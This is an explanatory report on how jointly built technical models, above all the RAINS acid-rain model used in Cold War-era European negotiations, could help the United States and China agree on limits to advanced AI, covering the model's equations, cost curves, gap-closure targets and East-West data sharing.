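# Jointly built technical models as a basis for rival powers agreeing on AI limits

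## What is a jointly built model, and how could it help rivals agree?

A jointly built technical model is a set of data and equations that several governments supply or check together and then use in negotiations. Governments have tried this mostly on environmental problems, where a treaty depends on quantities that nobody can see directly, such as how far a pollutant travels, how much harm it does and what a cut would cost. The best documented case is RAINS, a model of acid rain that researchers began in 1983 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, which had members from both sides of the Cold War. European governments used RAINS in the 1990s when negotiating binding cuts in air pollution.

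The United States and China face a similar problem with advanced artificial intelligence. Both are building powerful systems, and prominent researchers in both countries fear that such systems could escape human control. Neither government has much reason to trust what the other says about how capable or dangerous its systems are. Whether a shared model could help them agree on limits depends a good deal on the kind of disagreement between them.

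### From a model to a joint model

A model represents part of the world, so people can use it to answer a question more easily than by testing the real thing. For example, an engineer can calculate how a new power station will affect a lake a thousand kilometres away instead of building the station and waiting to see. The models that matter for treaties are quantitative, so anyone who enters the same numbers gets the same answer, and can change one number to see how the answer changes.

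An integrated assessment model links several of these calculations, from causes through effects to costs, so that its users can compare policies. *Acidification in Europe* (Alcamo, Amann and colleagues) described an early version of one such model, RAINS, which ran on a personal computer. Its linked submodels covered sulphur dioxide emissions, the cost of controlling them, the movement of sulphur through the atmosphere, and the acidity of forest soil and groundwater. According to *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007), an official could enter current plans and see their consequences up to 40 years ahead, or specify a desired result and ask for a cheap way to reach it.

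A joint model is a quantitative model whose data, assumptions and tests all the negotiating parties have supplied or checked. A model becomes joint through the assessment process around it. Hordijk (1995), in *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations*, distinguished integrated assessment as a process, which includes dealings between model builders and model users, from the model as a tool within that process. Hordijk complained that writers on the subject often confused the two.

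Parties can collaborate on a model to different degrees. In the loosest arrangement, they share only results. One government or an outside institute runs the model and distributes the output, which the others can accept or reject. If they share data, each party supplies figures about itself and may challenge everyone else's, but a single team still writes the equations. If they share construction, people from all the parties choose the equations, decide what to leave out and agree in advance which observations would count against the model.

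A model can count as joint if the parties share its data and may all inspect and test its assumptions. Sharing only the results is not enough. Access to the assumptions matters a great deal for AI, because two governments could agree on the exact number of chips in each other's data centres and the modellers could still get whatever answer they liked if one side alone set the assumption about how quickly chips lead to more capable AI.

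The usual alternative is for each party to bring its own experts. MIT Science Impact's *Joint Fact-Finding* points out that a technical question almost always has more than one defensible approach, so each side ends up with the data that suit its position and discounts the rest. Joint fact-finding, which this Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme recommends, is meant to replace those competing sets of evidence.

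### What an AI limit could bound

An AI limit is an agreed bound on the computing power, capability, pace or use of AI systems. Proposals already exist for limits of the first three kinds.

Computing power is the most physical of them, since training a leading model takes many chips and a great deal of electricity. Under one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would first notify each other of training runs above agreed thresholds and later move to verified limits.

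A capability limit restricts what an AI system can do, regardless of the resources used to build it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI prefers to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts unseen text, where lower is better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

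Limits on pace restrict how fast developers may advance, and a pause is the extreme case. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses "Plan A", a scenario from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, as a test case. In Plan A, the two countries strike a deal in 2029, halt their most advanced work in 2035, once AI systems match the best human experts, and resume it five years later. A limit on use forbids some application of the technology, such as letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon, without restricting its development.

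Negotiators would need a model to estimate something different for each kind of limit. To cap computing power, they need to know how much capability a given amount of computing produces, which changes as methods improve. A capability threshold makes sense only with some account of the harm that systems beyond it could cause. For a limit on pace, they most need to know how quickly a rival could catch up, and for a limit on use, how often the forbidden application would go wrong.

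### Disputes over facts and disputes over interests

If both governments accept the model, they can use it to settle disputes over facts, such as how likely a disaster is, but not disputes over interests, where they agree on what will happen but want different things. Hordijk and Amann saw a conflict of interests in air pollution, where policymakers could agree that a measure was worth its cost overall and still find it impossible to agree on who should pay.

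An invented example shows when a joint model can help. Two states, A and B, are considering a limit on AI capability. A state that crosses the limit would gain 10 units of whatever it values, but would lose 200 if a disaster followed. If the gain comes either way and the chance of disaster is p, crossing is worth 10 − 200p, which is positive when p is below the break-even point of 5%. A believes the chance is 10% and B believes it is 2%, so only A wants the limit. They then build a model together and both come to accept an estimate of 7%. B now expects to lose by crossing, so it agrees to the limit. If B's gain were 40 instead, its break-even point would be 20%, and it would still reject the limit after accepting the 7% estimate.

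| | Gain from crossing | Break-even chance of disaster | Value of crossing on the state's own estimate | Value of crossing at the shared 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | −10 (at 10%) | −4 |
| B | 10 | 5% | +6 (at 2%) | −4 |
| B with a larger gain | 40 | 20% | +36 (at 2%) | +26 |

The shared estimate does not have to be very exact. Any figure above 5% would persuade the first version of B to agree to a limit, so the model only has to show convincingly whether the true figure is above or below that break-even point. A range of 4% to 9% would not show this, and B could go on believing what it liked. The model could also undercut the case for a limit. If the two states had settled on 3%, A would have lost its own reason for wanting one, and a government that enters such an exercise has to be ready for that.

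In the version where B gains 40, the parties could still use a model to find out what they are really arguing about. Suppose A would also lose 200 in a disaster caused by B. At a 7% probability, A should be willing to pay up to 14 for B to hold back, but B would want at least 26. No payment would satisfy both, and more research on the probability would not help unless it changed the estimate a lot.

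Real governments are probably less sure of their own gains and losses than A and B are. Helm (1998), in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, studied acid rain negotiations, where states do not know the true model of the ecological system and so are uncertain about their own payoffs as well as everyone else's. A better model can change what a state believes its interests are, so the line between facts and interests is less sharp than in the example.

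The example is also kinder than the real contest in one respect. At 7%, crossing is a bad bet for the first version of B whatever A does. Between rivals, the value of crossing depends on whether the other side crosses too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built that dependence into a published counterpart of the break-even calculation. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and a loss of control costs both of them C. If the rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause as well once

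C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe, which they set at 0.85. The term σ is technological uncertainty, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1, q = 0.5), the threshold is about 1.6. A companion formula for the case where the rival is racing gives about 8.9 with the same inputs. Between the two figures, both states would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone.

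So agreeing on the danger can make both sides want a limit without making either keep it. Each also has to be able to see that the other complies. According to Gan, cooperation can hold only if each country's gain from the deal at least covers the cost of monitoring strict enough to discourage cheating. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a cheater needs less and less time to break out. With Gan's illustrative numbers, an agreement can be sustained for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

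None of this work supplies the shared belief itself. Roussel and colleagues remark that states act on the perceived cost of losing control, yet they give both players the same cost and leave differing beliefs to later research. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds an agreement stable unless one side thinks it has about a 74% chance of winning by defecting, but it assumes that both sides see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that signatories treat AI much as states treated nuclear war in the 1960s. Gan's baseline puts the probability of catastrophe in unrestrained development at 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example, with 25% as a lower case. These figures do not all measure the same thing, and some rest on surveys of researchers while others are one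 group's judgement. Neither government took part in producing any of them. If A and B in the example were real, they would have to choose from this literature, and B could find grounds in it for doubting any number that A put forward.

### What makes an assessment usable by both sides

In the invented example, B simply accepts the 7%. Scholars who study why officials use some scientific assessments and ignore others have a standard account of what that acceptance takes. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) names three tests. An assessment is credible if its audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient, or relevant, if it bears on a choice the audience has to make and is available when the audience has to make it. It is legitimate if the audience thinks the people who produced it were unbiased and took the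 audience's views and circumstances into account.

All of these are judgements by particular audiences, so the same document can pass in Washington and fail in Beijing. An assessment has to meet some minimum on every test with every audience. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored because it did not address questions they cared about. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved. That objection was about legitimacy, and it would have applied even if every number had been right. An assessment can also come too late. Hordijk recalls that the United States passed new acid rain legislation before its own integrated assessment was finished.

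The tests also conflict with each other. Letting officials help frame the questions makes an assessment more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Keeping officials out protects its credibility but makes it more likely that nobody needs the result. The conflict would be acute for a joint model of AI risk, because building the model together is the surest way to make it legitimate but also makes it easiest for two governments to trade one convenient parameter for another. Few ministers could check the equations themselves. People who can't do so judge credibility by who took part and which organisations backed the work, so the model's credibility would depend heavily on the choice of modellers.

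*Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* disputes the triad. Drawing on more than seventy interviews, it argues that the triad reflects scientists' views, and that policymakers care more about whether findings are applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible. But those interviews concerned urban water management, where modellers are not suspected of working for a hostile power. Legitimacy is much harder to disregard between rivals. Tuinstra, Hordijk and Kroeze (2006), in *Moving boundaries in transboundary air pollution*, applied the three tests to Europe's air pollution convention and concluded that how scientists and officials divided the work early on largely determined the outcome. If that is right, a government invited in after others have fixed the equations starts at a disadvantage that later openness may not repair.

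States can agree without a model. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* lists agreements they reached that way, including the first international step against acid rain, in 1985. It required every country to cut sulphur by the same 30%, a rule that could be written without a model. Negotiators needed a model when they began to consider obligations that differed from country to country.

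Acid rain is the main precedent for AI because the pollution crossed the Iron Curtain, so neither bloc could deal with it alone. Negotiators from both blocs worked from a single model, RAINS. According to Hordijk and Amann, it was the first computer model at the centre of a major international environmental negotiation.

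## How did the RAINS model turn emissions into national targets?

Negotiators who ask one country to cut its sulphur emissions by 80% and its neighbour to cut nothing have to justify each figure. RAINS let them do so with a chain of fairly simple calculations. Starting from the fuel each country expected to burn, users could estimate how much sulphur it would emit, where the sulphur would land, and whether the soils and lakes there could absorb it without damage.

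### Fuel, farms and emissions

For each country, fuel and sector of the economy, Alcamo and colleagues calculated yearly sulphur emissions as

S = E × (sc / hv) × (1 − sr) × (1 − x)

E is the energy used and hv is the heat value of the fuel, so E / hv is the weight of fuel burned. sc is the fuel's sulphur content, sr is the share of that sulphur that stays in the ash, and x is the share of the rest that pollution controls remove. Suppose a country's power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal a year, the coal is 1% sulphur, and 5% of that sulphur stays in the ash. The stations then emit 95 kilotonnes (kt) of sulphur a year. If they all installed scrubbers that catch 90% of it, they would emit 9.5 kt.

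The 1987 version repeated this calculation for eight fuels and five sectors in each of 27 countries, and added the sulphur that some industrial processes release without burning anything. The modellers adjusted the inputs until the results for 1980 matched that year's recorded emissions, the most complete and internationally consistent figures they had.

Future emissions depend on how much energy people will use, which nobody knows, so the modellers needed a baseline, a projection of what would happen without new commitments. In calculations for the negotiators, *Strategies for reducing sulfur dioxide emissions in Europe* (Amann, Bertok and colleagues, 1992) used each government's official energy forecast for the year 2000. Alcamo and colleagues knew that official forecasts sometimes describe what a government hopes for rather than what it expects. Users of RAINS could enter their own projections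 instead, and the program warned them about implausible ones, such as a great deal of hydropower in a country with few rivers.

Emissions of other pollutants had to be calculated differently. Nitrogen oxides come partly from the fuel and partly from the air, because a hot enough flame makes nitrogen and oxygen combine. The modellers therefore could not rely on the fuel's composition alone, and used an average emission per unit of energy for each fuel and sector. Ammonia comes mostly from farms, so to include it, *Simultaneous Optimization of Abatement Strategies for Ground-Level Ozone and Acidification* (Heyes, Schöpp and colleagues, 1997) added forecasts of how many farm animals each country would keep.

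### What a cut would cost

A power station can emit less sulphur by burning cleaner coal or oil, by adding limestone to the boiler, or by scrubbing the flue gas. The modellers estimated a cost per tonne for each option in each country. They treated some inputs as the same everywhere, such as the share of sulphur a scrubber removes. They also assumed a free market in equipment, so a scrubber would cost the same in Poland as in Britain. Other inputs varied from place to place, including the sulphur in the fuel, the size of the boilers, the hours they run each year and wages. Alcamo and colleagues wanted a common basis for comparing countries, and did not claim that the costs were exact.

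A cost curve ranks a country's options from cheapest to most expensive. It looks like a staircase, typically with about 30 steps. Each step's width is the number of tonnes an option removes, and its height is the cost per tonne. *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution* (Førsund, 1999) points out that the options cannot always be added one after another, because some exclude each other. A plant can use an ordinary scrubber or an advanced one, but has no use for both, so a country that wants the deepest cuts must drop the ordinary scrubber from its plan.

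The cost of reducing emissions rises steeply as the cuts get deeper. Amann and colleagues estimated that the cuts governments already planned would bring Europe's emissions 39% below their 1980 level by 2000, at about 15 billion Deutschmarks (DM) a year. Applying every technical control in the model would cut them by 88%, for DM 84 billion.

In the 1992 calculations, these curves left out fuel switching and any energy saving beyond what the official forecasts already assumed, although the 1987 version could put a rough price on switching fuels. Alcamo, Shaw and Hordijk (1991), in *Science and Strategies in Europe*, estimated that energy efficiency and renewable energy could by themselves cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 60% from their 1980 level, although they had not worked out the cost and expected it to take decades. RAINS may therefore have overstated the cost of deep cuts.

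### Where the pollution lands

Sulphur dioxide usually stays in the air for a day or two, long enough to cross several borders. To work out where it went, the modellers relied on EMEP, the programme of Europe's air pollution convention that measures pollution and computes how it travels. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute in Oslo ran EMEP's computer model, which followed parcels of air across the continent and tracked the sulphur they picked up and lost.

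RAINS used only a summary of those results, called a transfer matrix. This is a table of how much of each country's emissions lands in each receiving area. By the early 1990s it had 38 sources, mostly countries but also regions of the former Soviet Union and sea areas with heavy shipping. The receiving areas were about 700 map squares, each 150 kilometres wide. The deposition in square j is then

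d(j) = Σᵢ t(ij) × E(i) + b(j)

where E(i) is what country i emits, t(ij) is the share of it that lands in square j, and b(j) is the background from natural sources and other continents.

In an invented example, countries A and B each emit 100 kt of sulphur a year. A lake district receives 30% of A's emissions, 10% of B's and no sulphur from other sources. Its deposition is 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 40 kt a year.

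The formula is linear, so if A halves its emissions, it halves its contribution to every square in Europe, whatever B does. The real atmosphere is not exactly linear, but tests with the EMEP model suggested that the approximation was reasonable for yearly totals and for whole countries. Linearity also helped negotiators, because they could read each country's contribution at every lake and forest from the matrix and add the contributions to get the total. If the harm from a tonne of A's emissions had depended on what B emitted, the two could have argued over who was responsible for it.

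The modellers also averaged the weather across years. Førsund puts the uncertainty from changing weather at 9 to 15%, so a matrix based on a single year would have burdened some countries because of that year's winds. Amann and colleagues averaged over five years, and by 1997 Heyes and colleagues were averaging over eleven.

The matrix also assumes that the pattern of emissions within each country stays fixed. A tonne cut in Scotland therefore counts the same as a tonne cut in Kent, though emissions from the two places land in different areas. Heyes and colleagues accepted this simplification because earlier work had found that the error was no larger than the model's other uncertainties.

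These simplifications made RAINS fast. According to Hordijk and Amann, officials could learn to use it in a few hours and usually had an answer within minutes. A full atmospheric model would have represented the physics more accurately, but delegates could not have used it to test a proposal between meetings.

### How much the land can take

The same acid deposition can kill the fish in one lake and leave another unharmed, because soils formed from limestone neutralise acid more easily than soils formed from granite. Scientists express this sensitivity as a critical load, the maximum yearly deposition of a pollutant that an ecosystem can take without long-term damage, according to present knowledge. For sulphur, an expert group had recommended critical loads of about 0.2 to 2 grams per square metre, depending on the ecosystem.

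The exceedance is the amount by which deposition is above the critical load. If the lake district in the example has a critical load of 20 kt, its exceedance is 40 − 20 = 20 kt. (Spread over a single map square, 20 kt comes to about 0.9 grams per square metre, so the invented number is not a silly one.)

A map square may contain thousands of ecosystems, each with its own critical load. By 1997 scientists had calculated more than half a million critical loads across Europe, mostly for forest soils. For each square, the modellers used the fifth percentile, which is the deposition that would protect all but the most sensitive 5% of the ecosystem area. If they had protected the most sensitive ecosystem in every square, one unusual bog could have decided how much several countries had to spend. The extreme values also seem to have been among the least reliable. When Amann and colleagues corrected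 critical loads for calcium and similar minerals that neutralise acid, some first-percentile values came out negative, which makes no physical sense.

### Closing part of the gap

The convention's long-term aim was to bring deposition down to the critical load everywhere, but this was not possible in the early 1990s. Amann and colleagues calculated with the model that, even with every available control, 4% of Europe's ecosystems would stay above their critical loads, including 58% of those in Norway and 35% in the Netherlands. They then tried a looser target of one and a half times the critical load, but had to leave out 44 squares that still could not meet it.

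So negotiators had to agree on how much damage to tolerate for the time being, and on a fair way of spreading it. The solution they adopted was gap closure, an idea that Førsund credits to the Norwegian meteorologist Anton Eliassen. A gap closure target removes the same share x of the exceedance in every square:

target(j) = d(j) − x × [d(j) − critical load(j)]

Here d(j) is the deposition in an agreed starting year. With a 60% gap closure, the target for the lake district is 40 − 0.6 × 20 = 28 kt.

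The rule treats every place alike in that each moves the same fraction of the way to safety. It also reduces hundreds of local targets to one number that delegates can negotiate. The starting year needs to be chosen with some care because, as Førsund notes, governments could influence the figures for a forecast year but not for a past one.

How far to close the gap is not a scientific question, and Heyes and colleagues call setting targets "a genuinely political task". A low x can achieve very little. When Amann and colleagues tried closing the gap by 30%, measured from 1990, the cheapest solution cut Europe's emissions by less than governments already planned.

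RAINS also did not estimate the monetary value of damage to lakes and forests. Economists would normally want such an estimate, because without it nobody can tell whether a target is worth its cost. But leaving it out probably made agreement easier. Delegates could discuss emissions from British power stations without first agreeing on the value of Norwegian fish. They only had to accept a threshold and decide how quickly to approach it.

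The fifth percentile had a weakness that mattered more as the targets got tighter. Two squares could have the same deposition of 40 and the same fifth-percentile critical load of 20, which would give them the same target of 28. If most ecosystems could take 35 in the first square but only 25 in the second, meeting the target would protect most of the first square's ecosystems but few of the second's. The modellers therefore later turned to average accumulated exceedance, which is the area-weighted average of the exceedance of every ecosystem in a square, and set targets to reduce that average by a given share. This method uses all the data, but as Førsund observes, it assumes that damage is proportional to exceedance and comparable between a forest and a bog, and neither is certain.

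### Running the model forwards and backwards

In scenario mode, the user chooses the energy forecast and the controls, and the model computes the results. Alcamo and colleagues used this mode to compare a 30% cut in every country with a much stricter package of controls. Their version also simulated how soils lose their ability to neutralise acid over decades. Under the 30% cut, 27% of West German forest soils were in the most acid class by 2000 and 53% by 2040. Under the stricter package, the figures were 5% and 6%. Damage kept accumulating under the 30% cut long after emissions had levelled off, so a negotiator who looked only as far as 2000 would have missed about half of it.

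In optimisation mode, the user sets the environmental target and the computer searches for the cheapest way to meet it. In symbols, it chooses every country's emissions E(i) so as to

minimise Σᵢ C(i)(E(i))

subject to Σᵢ t(ij) × E(i) + b(j) ≤ target(j) for every square j

where C(i)(E(i)) is what country i must spend, according to its cost curve, to bring its emissions down to E(i). No country can emit more than its baseline or less than its technical minimum. With a staircase for each cost curve and a linear transfer matrix, this is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The program could also answer related questions, such as where a fixed budget would remove the most sulphur.

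The resulting cuts were uneven. In one early run, Alcamo and colleagues looked for the cheapest way to keep deposition across Europe at or below 5 grams per square metre. The solution required West Germany to cut its emissions by 84% from their 1980 level and Czechoslovakia by 79%, but required no cuts from Spain or Greece. Spain emitted more sulphur than West Germany, but much less of it landed where deposition was high.

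In their 1991 report, Alcamo and colleagues estimated that stopping the acidification of Central Europe's soils would cost DM 52 billion a year if every country cut its emissions by the same percentage, about 70%. The optimised plan would reach the same deposition target for DM 15.4 billion a year, while cutting Europe's total emissions by only 23%.

An optimised plan can never cost more than a uniform one in the same model, because the uniform cut is one of the plans included in the search. The size of the difference is the interesting result, and that estimate is only as reliable as the cost curves and the transfer matrix.

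### A cheaper plan that is less equal

The lake district shows how the savings arise. Its deposition has to fall by 12 kt, from 40 kt to 28 kt. Suppose that removing sulphur costs 500 euros a tonne in both countries. If A and B make equal cuts, each must cut 30%, or 30 kt, and the total cost is 30 million euros. But a tonne cut in A reduces deposition on the lakes three times as much as a tonne cut in B. A could meet the target alone by cutting 40 kt (0.3 × 40 = 12), which would cost 20 million euros.

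A pays the full 20 million cost of the cheaper plan. Under equal cuts, A and B would each have paid 15 million, so the cheaper plan leaves A 5 million worse off and B 15 million better off. If the lakes are in B, A is also paying to protect B's fish.

In practice, each further tonne costs more to cut, so the cheapest plan usually includes cuts in more countries. Suppose A's first 35 kt cost 500 euros a tonne and anything beyond that costs 2,000. The last 5 kt in A would then cost 10 million euros. Cutting 15 kt in B would help the lakes just as much, since each tonne cut there has a third of the effect, and it would cost 7.5 million. The cheapest plan now has both countries cutting, though still by different amounts.

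| | A cuts | B cuts | Lake deposition | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 30 kt | 30 kt | 28 kt | €15m | €15m | €30m |
| Cheapest plan, flat costs | 40 kt | 0 | 28 kt | €20m | €0 | €20m |
| Cheapest plan, rising costs in A | 35 kt | 15 kt | 28 kt | €17.5m | €7.5m | €25m |

Førsund derives the general rule behind these results. Each square that only just meets its target has a shadow price, the amount Europe would save if the target there were one tonne looser. The value of cutting a tonne in a given country is the share of that tonne that lands in each square times the shadow price there, added up over all the squares. A control belongs in the cheapest plan if it costs less per tonne than that value. In the last row of the table, the shadow price is 5,000 euros and a tonne cut in A is worth 1,500 euros, so the cheapest plan includes A's 500-euro controls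 but not its 2,000-euro ones.

Squares that do better than their targets have a shadow price of zero, so they have no influence on the plan. In practice most squares were like this, and a few difficult ones determined who had to cut emissions. Schopp, Amann and colleagues (1999), in *Integrated assessment of European air pollution emission control strategies*, report many discussions about these "binding grids", because a strict target in one isolated square could cost a great deal and do little good. They tried letting a country miss its target in one square if it did better than required in others.

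The real distribution of costs was at least as uneven as in the example. In the run that aimed at one and a half times the critical load, Amann and colleagues found that Poland would have to spend 1.81% of its GDP a year and Romania 1.50%. The European average was 0.36%, and Greece, Portugal and Turkey would pay nothing. Hordijk and Amann concede that a uniform cut at least appears fair, and that unequal cuts can distort competition between industries.

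Payments between countries could in principle solve this problem. In the flat-cost case, B could pay A between 5 and 15 million euros and both would be better off than under equal cuts. A payment of 10 million would leave each country with a cost of 10 million. *A Scheme for Sharing the Costs of Reducing Sulfur Emissions in Europe* (Bergman, Cesar and Klaassen, 1990) used RAINS to work out such an arrangement. It considered the risk that governments would lie about their costs, and argued that cooperation might still be worthwhile and that others could check the cost figures. European governments never made such payments. Førsund points to the polluter-pays principle, which rules them out and which the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, had adopted in the 1970s. Without such payments, negotiators had to choose between a cheap plan, an equal one, or something in between.

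### Nitrogen, ammonia and ozone

Sulphur was easier to model than nitrogen. Nitrogen oxides and ammonia also acidify soils, but they over-fertilise them too, so plants that thrive on nitrogen crowd out the others. A linear matrix could still represent how nitrogen travels, but a single number could no longer describe the critical load. A lake that receives too much acid may recover if sulphur falls a lot, if nitrogen falls a lot, or if both fall a little. Scientists therefore replaced the number with a curve of all the combinations of sulphur and nitrogen that an ecosystem can tolerate. There was then no unique way to measure the exceedance, the amount by which deposition is above the critical load, so they used the shortest distance from the present deposition to the curve.

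Ground-level ozone could not be added up source by source, because it is not emitted directly. It forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, such as the vapours from petrol and solvents, and the amount depends on the mix. Where nitrogen oxides are very concentrated, cutting them a little can produce more ozone. Heyes and colleagues found that the cuts already planned would increase plants' exposure to ozone in parts of north-western Europe, and that deeper cuts would reverse the effect.

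EMEP had a model of this chemistry, but it was far too slow for an optimisation that has to try thousands of combinations. The IIASA team therefore had EMEP's model run many times with different emissions, and fitted a simpler equation to the results:

O₃(j) = k(j) + Σᵢ [a(ij)v(i) + b(ij)n(i) + c(ij)n(i)²] + α(j)N(j)² + N(j) Σᵢ h(ij)v(i)

Here v(i) and n(i) are country i's emissions of volatile compounds and of nitrogen oxides. N(j) is the nitrogen oxides, from all countries, that the air has picked up on its way to square j. The other letters are coefficients the modellers estimated separately for each of about 600 squares. The terms a and b work like the old transfer matrix. The squared terms are there because ozone does not change in proportion to nitrogen oxides. The last term multiplies the two pollutants, so the effect of a tonne of solvent vapour from France depends on how much nitrogen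 oxide Germany and everyone else emits, and a single matrix entry can no longer describe a country's effect.

Averaging the weather no longer worked well either. Schopp and colleagues found that with identical emissions, ozone above the level that matters for health could double or halve from one summer to the next. The cheapest cut for a given country could differ by up to 40% depending on which year's weather they used. Preparing for the worst year was expensive, and the worst year varied from place to place. As a compromise, they used five years of weather, ignored the hardest year in each grid square and required the plan to meet its target in the other four.

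The modellers' measure of harm to health was also a compromise. The World Health Organization advised that ozone should not exceed 60 parts per billion averaged over eight hours. The optimisation could not handle individual days, so the modellers added up the ozone above 60 over six months and treated a total of zero as meeting the guideline. They warned that totals above zero did not correspond to any known level of risk.

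Countries' ozone problems differed even more than their sulphur problems, so targeting could still bring large gains. *Integrated Assessment of Air Pollution and Greenhouse Gases Mitigation in Europe* (Cofala, Amann and colleagues, 2010) presents results from the preparations for the 1999 protocol. Uniform rules, such as equal percentage cuts for every country or equal emissions per person, cost up to five times as much as the optimised plan for the same reduction in people's exposure.

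By then RAINS had become GAINS, which also covers greenhouse gases. GAINS uses map squares 50 kilometres wide and about 1,500 control measures for air pollutants alone. Its optimisation method differs from that of RAINS, but Wagner and Schöpp ran both models on the same data and got almost the same results.

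## How did governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain come to trust one model?

In the early 1980s, national studies of acid rain routinely drew accusations of bias, and some British scientists denied that British emissions were harming Scandinavian lakes. A government that disliked the cuts RAINS assigned to it could have dismissed the model as the work of its opponents, and many people would have believed it. RAINS largely escaped such accusations, partly because of where its builders worked and partly because each government could check the model's numbers for its own country. The Soviet Union, however, kept some of its most important numbers secret until the end of the Cold War.

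### An institute with members in both blocs

The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded IIASA in October 1972, after six years of effort backed by President Lyndon Johnson and Premier Alexei Kosygin. Scientific organisations in the member countries paid for it, so no single government controlled its budget.

IIASA was neutral between the blocs, but it had a stake in the success of RAINS. In the early 1980s the US government stopped supporting the institute and the US National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership. *Acid Rain* (Rindzevičiūtė 2016), a chapter of a history drawn from IIASA's archives, describes the institute as anxious to prove its use to governments. Its director, Buzz Holling, hoped that an acid rain model would "enhance the Institute's credibility and visibility". Finland's environment ministry provided some of the project's money, and the oil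 company Shell provided a little.

RAINS put no monetary value on damage to nature, partly because the team could not afford an economic research assistant. American and British negotiators had wanted a full cost-benefit analysis, but Soviet officials objected because it rested on market principles. Leen Hordijk, the Dutch economist who led the project from 1984, also distrusted it because he had seen officials pick a single figure out of a range and ignore the uncertainty. He later removed that part of the model, which also resolved the Soviet objection.

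### Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow

The Soviet Union had its own reasons for joining, which its chief negotiator, Valentin Sokolovsky, explains in *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history of the air pollution convention by people who worked on it. Moscow wanted a high-level European conference on the environment and was looking for a subject that Western governments could not easily refuse. A Soviet institute had found that several times more acid deposition reached the European part of the country from abroad than Soviet sources sent west, and that this deposition cost farming more than $150 million a year. In 1978 Soviet and Norwegian officials agreed that Norway should propose a convention, because Western European governments tended to reject Moscow's proposals.

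EMEP, the monitoring programme that later became part of the convention, had already started. Its steering body first met in August 1977, with a Dutch chairman and vice-chairmen from Hungary, Sweden, the Soviet Union and Britain. The Norwegian Institute for Air Research coordinated the chemical measurements. Centres at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute in Oslo and the Soviet weather service in Moscow calculated how pollution travelled. The Soviet modellers had tested their method on fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and concluded that they could compare the two centres' results.

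The measurements were poor at first. They improved after the national laboratories took part in round-robin exercises, in which every laboratory analyses the same samples, and after Norwegian experts began visiting the stations. Eastern governments were slow to let the experts in. The Moscow centre also lacked computing power. US export controls barred it from buying a Western machine, and participants remember that it took serious diplomacy to get one modern portable computer to Moscow.

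EMEP's experts also worked to keep diplomats out of technical matters. UN practice required delegates to approve reports in English, French and Russian. After several confrontations with the ambassadors in Geneva, the experts won the right to approve their conclusions in English only. The steering body's officers also met informally, often over vodka in the hotel where the Moscow centre's staff stayed, and settled questions that the official sessions had not resolved.

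Money also caused friction, because the Nordic countries, the Soviet Union and the UN's environment programme paid for most of the central work in the early years. A 1984 protocol divided the cost among the parties according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget.

### What the Soviet Union reported, and what it kept back

To calculate where sulphur lands, EMEP's modellers needed to know how much each square of a map grid emitted. The Soviet Union would report its national total but refused to give figures for the squares. According to Sokolovsky, those figures would have revealed where the country's heavy industry was, and so what an enemy would want to bomb. He thought the United States had similar worries, since it did not commit to giving EMEP a map of its emissions either.

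At a meeting in Oslo in November 1978, the experts found a way round this. Moscow would calculate how pollution spread inside the Soviet Union and send Oslo only the result at the border. The plan divided the western border into 150-kilometre segments. For each segment, Moscow would report how much sulphur crossed it at least every six hours, and separate Soviet sulphur from sulphur that had only passed through. Oslo would send the same kind of figures for pollution blowing east. The Moscow centre calculated these flows, for Soviet allies as well, until 1991.

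The arrangement kept the map secret but made the Soviet figures harder to check. Modellers in Oslo received the results of a calculation without seeing its most important input. They could compare the results with measurements from stations on their own side of the border, but they could not repeat the calculation. A government that wanted to keep the location of its data centres secret could offer a rival the same arrangement, but its figures would also be harder to check.

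Waldegrave (1986), a British minister, gave Parliament a total of 12 million tonnes for Soviet sulphur dioxide emissions in 1983. He warned that it covered only the part of the country inside EMEP's grid, so he could not work out emissions per person.

RAINS could work despite some of these gaps, because its builders could estimate a country's total emissions from energy statistics without knowing where any factory stood. They depended on EMEP to model the movement of pollution. Hordijk wrote directly to Western scientists, but IIASA's director had to approach Yuri Izrael, the head of the Soviet weather service, to get data from the Moscow centre. Gonzalez (2001) reports in *Transboundary Air Pollution* that EMEP's own modellers filled gaps too, by taking figures from open sources, asking experts for estimates, and drawing a straight line between known years.

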